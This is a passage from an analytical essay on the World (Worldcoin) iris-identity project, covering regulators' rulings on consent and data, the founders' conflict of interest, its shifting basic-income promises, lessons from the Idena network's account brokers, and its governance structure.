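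BayLDA's reasoning about the money is weak because it uses the price of one coin, and new users receive several. But Kieran's conclusion is too strong. If World cancelled a departing user's ID immediately and kept the shares for another year, a person could hold several IDs in succession but never two at once. That would protect a monthly payment, though not a one-off payment or a permanent ban.

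BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) announced the order on 19 December of that year, after consultation with the other European authorities concerned. For its European operations, the foundation must:

- obtain explicit consent before storing people's iris data and comparing newcomers with it;
- give users a way to delete that data, including the shares;
- delete the codes and shares it collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024;
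- stop using stored data for comparisons until it meets the requirements on consent and deletion.

The company would owe €440,000 in penalty payments if it failed to comply on every point, and BayLDA left open the possibility of separate fines. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, and the company has appealed. In May 2025 TIME reported that BayLDA was reassessing the decision.

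### Consent and payment

People complained about consent before Worldcoin's official launch. In 2022 MIT Technology Review interviewed people in six countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan, about the company's field tests. It reported that Worldcoin used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than it acknowledged, and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. BuzzFeed News reported the same month that some recruits felt cheated over the cryptocurrency they had been promised.

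Courts and regulators later objected to the payments. Brazil's data protection authority banned payment for iris scans in January 2025. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that Worldcoin had used WLD to induce people to consent and had not properly assessed the risks to their data. It ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya. In October 2025, the Philippine privacy commission told the project to stop collecting data because it considered the payments "undue influence".

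Payment does not always make consent worthless, since people are also paid to take part in medical trials. The foundation told BayLDA that its project was a voluntary offer, and some people do turn it down. A 75-year-old woman in Seoul told TIME she had refused a scan because nobody really knew how her iris might be used. But money matters more when people are poor or do not know what they are agreeing to. The student who told the magazine he had come for the money accepted the privacy terms without reading them, and said nobody had explained them to him. World could meet the objection by ending the payments, but it would lose what has so far been its main attraction.

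BayLDA also found a problem with the consent form, in which users agreed to let Worldcoin compute their iris code and check it against the database, but not to let it keep the code for checking later users. For that, Worldcoin relied on its own "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud. Users could therefore withdraw their consent only between ticking the box and finishing the scan, a period of minutes or at most days. BayLDA said the combination of a reward and permanent storage gave the impression that the foundation wanted to buy people's iris codes. Adding consent to storage to the form would not settle the dispute over deletion, because the GDPR lets people withdraw that consent later.

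In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found Worldcoin's collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" and ordered it to stop scanning there. The commissioner saw no need for face images because an operator standing beside the Orb could see that a customer was human. That argument is strong if the operator is trustworthy, but Worldcoin paid its operators for each sign-up and had reason not to rely on their word. The commissioner also objected to keeping images for up to ten years to train AI.

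Spain suspended the project's data collection in March 2024. According to the law firm Letslaw, the Spanish regulator objected that Worldcoin gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let users withdraw consent. Spain's National Court upheld the suspension, and in June 2024 Tools for Humanity made a binding commitment to keep its Spanish operations closed. Portugal also imposed a 90-day suspension in March 2024, on similar grounds. Biometric Update reported that Indonesia blocked World's services in 2025 after the government found irregularities in the local operators' registration.

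### Altman's interest in both the problem and the remedy

Some critics object to who is asking for the data. TIME described the problem World wants to solve as "partly of Altman's own making". Biometric Update's *World puzzled by lack of public trust in massive technology corporations* said that "instead of turning off the hose, Altman and Blania are selling towels." The article blamed ChatGPT for most of the AI content that worries World, but the figure it cited, 8,000% growth in AI-generated content between 2022 and 2024, is not broken down by whose models produced the content.

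The founders responded to the privacy concerns at the 2025 summit of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Altman said people needed time to become comfortable with new technology, and that he was "not sure where the perception comes from" that technology leaders neglect privacy. Blania said that people using a World ID stay anonymous to the platforms they visit, and that regulators should employ more engineers to understand such systems. Neither founder addressed the conflict of interest in these remarks.

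In an interview with TIME, Altman conceded that one could call AI systems posing as humans a downside of AI, though he would not naturally put it that way. Asked about the influence he and other investors stood to gain, he said it would be bad if an early group had a lot of control over the system, and that decentralisation would prevent this. Blania told the magazine, "I'm really excited to make a lot of money."

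The conflict of interest does not make the founders' diagnosis wrong. Other companies also build AI that can pass for human, and Altman's interests are mixed, since strict human checks could hinder OpenAI's own agents. But the conflict is a good reason not to take the founders' word on privacy. Outsiders can read the published code, but they have to trust the institutions that hold the shares not to combine them.

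## The promise to share AI's wealth and control

World's founders said that, besides telling people from machines, it could help share the wealth AI creates and give people everywhere a say in how AI is governed. Both promises depend on other organisations giving up money or power. Blania has stopped talking about basic income.

### How the basic-income claim changed

Altman was interested in basic income before World existed. A study he partly funded in 2016 paid people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month. According to a June 2021 Bloomberg story republished by NDTV, he discussed in a 2019 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen how a system that could send money to everyone might remove the need for governments to redistribute it. Speaking to Bloomberg, Altman wondered whether technology could help redistribute wealth worldwide.

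According to the 2023 launch letter, Worldcoin might "eventually" show "a potential path to AI-funded UBI". The white paper's introduction, in WorldDAO's copy, makes the same claim without "eventually". Altman was more cautious when he spoke to Reuters at the launch. According to Tong, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman launches Worldcoin crypto UBI project*, he said that a world with a basic income was "very far in the future" and that he had no clear idea who would hand out the money. He thought Worldcoin was laying the groundwork.

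Later that year, an adviser from the Federal Reserve asked Blania at OpenAI how the technology would lead to a basic income. Blania said a company like OpenAI could decide to share a percentage of its revenue with everyone on Worldcoin. "We are not solving UBI in any way or shape," he added, and he agreed that Worldcoin was only the infrastructure for paying it. He also agreed with a questioner that the project's own handouts would eventually run out, and that large payments would need AI to make the economy more productive.

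In May 2024 Altman suggested an alternative he called "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the processing power behind a future AI model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. For anyone with little use for the computing power, this would amount to a cash payment that varied with the market price. The plan would still require an AI company to give away computing power and someone to make sure that nobody collected twice.

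Blania told TIME that by 2025 he had "made the decision to stop talking" about basic income at Tools for Humanity. He called it "one potential answer" and access to the latest AI models another. Altman told the magazine, "I still don't know what the right answer is." Rajan (2026) recounts in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* that Altman later told the podcaster Theo Von he used to be excited about basic income but would now want an ownership share in whatever AI creates.

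In an April 2026 policy paper, Altman's company, OpenAI, proposed a version of that idea, with a public wealth fund and dividends for citizens, and Altman called it a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). By June there was a plan, linked to both OpenAI and President Trump, for AI companies to start such a fund by donating shares to the US government. Fortune (2026) reported industry estimates that the donations would be between 1% and 5% of each company. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth roughly $150 per American, as a holding, not a yearly payment.

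This plan gives World no obvious role. A government can use its tax and benefit records to pay its citizens, without scanning their eyes. The plan also relies on the state, which in 2019 Altman had hoped to bypass. World's own documents now put little emphasis on the subject. Neither the World Foundation's statement of its aims, as of February 2026, nor the June 2026 strategy paper mentions a basic income.

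### What a worldwide payment would need

A worldwide basic income needs money, a list that includes each person exactly once, and a way to send the payments. World can supply a list and a payment app, though the app reaches more people than the list. In January 2026 the app had nearly 40 million users, of whom a little over 17 million were verified, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*.

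The money is the hard part, as a hypothetical example shows. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Fortune repeated in December. Suppose the company gave 10% of that, or $5 billion a year, to World's users:

- Each of 18 million verified users would get about $280 a year.
- If all 8 billion people had signed up, each would get about 63 cents a year.

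OpenAI has made no such commitment. Paying World's current 18 million users $1,000 a month, the amount paid in the study Altman helped fund, would cost $216 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's revenue. AI companies may become far richer, but a sizeable worldwide payment would take a large share of a whole industry's income, probably collected through taxes. A better way of counting people would not help raise that money.

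### Why WLD is not a basic income

World already pays its users regularly, but in WLD. It creates the coins itself, so it can reward people for signing up at no cost, as TIME pointed out. A coin is worth only what a buyer will pay for it. On launch day the price on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, started at 15 cents, peaked at $5.29 and stood at $2.49 by mid-morning in London, according to Tong. When a user sells WLD to buy food, the money comes from the coin's buyer, who often hopes its price will rise, and no AI company contributes.

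The founders also describe WLD as a way to give users ownership. TIME reports that 75% of all WLD is for people to claim when they sign up or refer others, and that the other 25% goes to Tools for Humanity's investors and staff, including Altman and Blania. Blania had told the OpenAI audience that users would get 80%.

The users' 75% of WLD comes to little per person if everyone gets a share. In May 2025 TIME put the value of all WLD at around $12 billion, warning that most of the coins were not in circulation and that the price had swung wildly. At that valuation, the users' share would be worth $9 billion, or a little over a dollar for each person on earth. The insiders' 25% would be worth $3 billion, shared among far fewer people. Early users can get much more than a dollar, but only because most people have not claimed a share.

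Some of the users' portion may also go to others. The World Foundation describes the 75% more loosely than TIME does, as being for the project's "community". According to Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol*, the foundation uses WLD where it can to pay Orb operators and fund grants and business partnerships. It also transferred 93.7 million WLD to Tools for Humanity in a single batch, for reaching project milestones. If those coins came out of the 75%, part of the community's share went to a company whose investors and staff already had the other 25%.

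### Lessons from Idena

Even with enough money and a perfect list, the payments might not stay with the people on it. Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, tried to give each verified human one vote and an equal reward without using biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all its users logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to tell a meaningful sequence of pictures from a jumbled one. Bots could not solve the puzzles at the time, and hardly anyone could solve two sets at once.

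To deter people from selling their accounts, Idena also locked up 20% of each user's earnings. Withdrawing that money destroyed the account, so a buyer had to worry that the seller would withdraw it straight after the sale.

The defences worked, but operators began paying people in local currency to solve the puzzles. The operators kept the private keys, the secret codes that control an account, and some gave their recruits modified software that hid the keys from them. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, in *Compressed to 0*, traced payments on the blockchain and found many accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. One operator in Russia told Idena's team about a pool of more than 500 people.

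By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. The payments that led to this concentration were small, with a median of $14 per session for roughly 15 minutes' work. But median wages were about $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator could pay people well by local standards and still keep most of the money.

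Nikulin, one of the study's authors, founded Idena and had little reason to exaggerate its failure, which makes the study more credible. The main uncertainty is how many of the recruits were exploited. Some users may have joined pools willingly to avoid the technical work, and the blockchain records look the same in either case.

The 40% figure does not transfer directly to World. Idena had only about 6,000 accounts after 18 months, and half its rewards went to accounts that kept a computer running around the clock. An operator could do this for hundreds of people at a far lower cost per person than if each did it alone. World's users need only a phone, and Face Auth makes it harder to use someone's World ID without them.

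The same incentive applies to World. Idena's operators had to bring their recruits back every few weeks, but someone who buys a World ID may need its original owner only once, unless the service requires a new face check. In that case, the buyer can pay the owner for a selfie, much as Idena's operators paid people to solve puzzles. The hypothetical $280 a year is also within the range Idena paid, which was $14 every one to three weeks, or about $240 to $730 a year. A larger basic income would make controlling other people's accounts more profitable. Iris scans can establish that 500 accounts belong to 500 people without establishing that those people keep the money.

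### A vote on how AI is run

The founders' political promise has the same weakness. The launch letter said Worldcoin could "enable global democratic processes", and Blania told the OpenAI audience that he expected it to support worldwide governance of AI systems before it delivered a basic income. He suggested that the two companies experiment with democratic governance together.

World ID could let an online poll count each person only once without collecting anyone's name. But it would not determine the poll's questions or require an AI company to follow the result. World's current users would also not be a representative electorate, since many of them joined for the free cryptocurrency. And if brokers controlled people's accounts, as on Idena, they could cast those people's votes as well as collect their money.

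World could start by letting users govern World itself. Tools for Humanity has committed to handing them control of the protocol over time, but its 2023 white paper called community governance "perhaps the most formidable challenge of the entire project". Blania said that year that decentralisation was the hardest engineering problem he faced and that at least two of the research questions involved were unsolved. In December 2023 he told Fortune there would be no timetable, because the people involved defined decentralisation so differently.

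The project has given up some control since then, though little of it has gone to users:

- Tools for Humanity has transferred its core intellectual property, including patents on the Orb, to the foundation, according to WorldDAO's *Governance*.
- Outside institutions have held the iris data since June 2025.
- World has published more of its code, including a toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs described by McConvey (2026), in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*. Others can inspect and reuse such code, but that gives them no vote on what World does next.

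Formal power lies with the foundation's board, which had four directors in February 2026. The foundation has no members, owners or shareholders who could vote them out. Its founding documents allow for a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members make decisions by voting through a blockchain. The DAO can send the board recommendations, which the board must carry out "with best efforts", subject to the law and the directors' duties to the foundation. This gives the DAO more than an advisory role, but the directors decide when those duties prevent them from acting. In October 2024, Biometric Update asked who was in charge under this arrangement, even if everyone was a co-owner.

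### A counterweight or a new centre of power?

Altman responds to such doubts by saying that control will spread as the network grows. When TIME asked why the public should trust the promise, given how often OpenAI's structure had changed, he said that "the network will be owned and governed by a lot of people". He also assumed that most token holders would have begun to sell by the time the project succeeded. Under the plan, other companies could build rival apps and even Orbs, so Tools for Humanity would have to compete for users.

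Such competition would limit what Tools for Humanity could charge, but every rival would still depend on the same list of verified people and on whoever set the rules for joining it. The founders also want that list to be very hard to do without. Blania told the OpenAI audience that outrageous success would mean becoming to this technology what Facebook was to social networks, and that if Worldcoin failed, nothing like it was likely to replace it. In the same talk, he confirmed that the project could cancel a World ID if it came from a compromised Orb. Any secure system needs that power, but if people relied on World ID for their income or their vote, whoever held that power could cut them off from both.

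Divya Siddarth, who founded the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, gives World qualified support. She told TIME that the internet will inevitably need some way to prove that users are human, and that the question is whether it will protect privacy or be centralised and become "a big security nightmare that enables a lot of surveillance". She said World ID has "some issues" but that "something in this direction is necessary".

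Her argument supports building some system of this kind but has much less bearing on who should run it. World has made real progress on privacy by moving the iris data to independent institutions. It has done less to spread power, because the foundation's directors can keep the final say even if the foundation holds the patents and publishes the code. The claim that World counters concentrated power would be much stronger if users could remove the directors, or if someone other than the foundation could decide which Orbs to trust and whose World ID to cancel.
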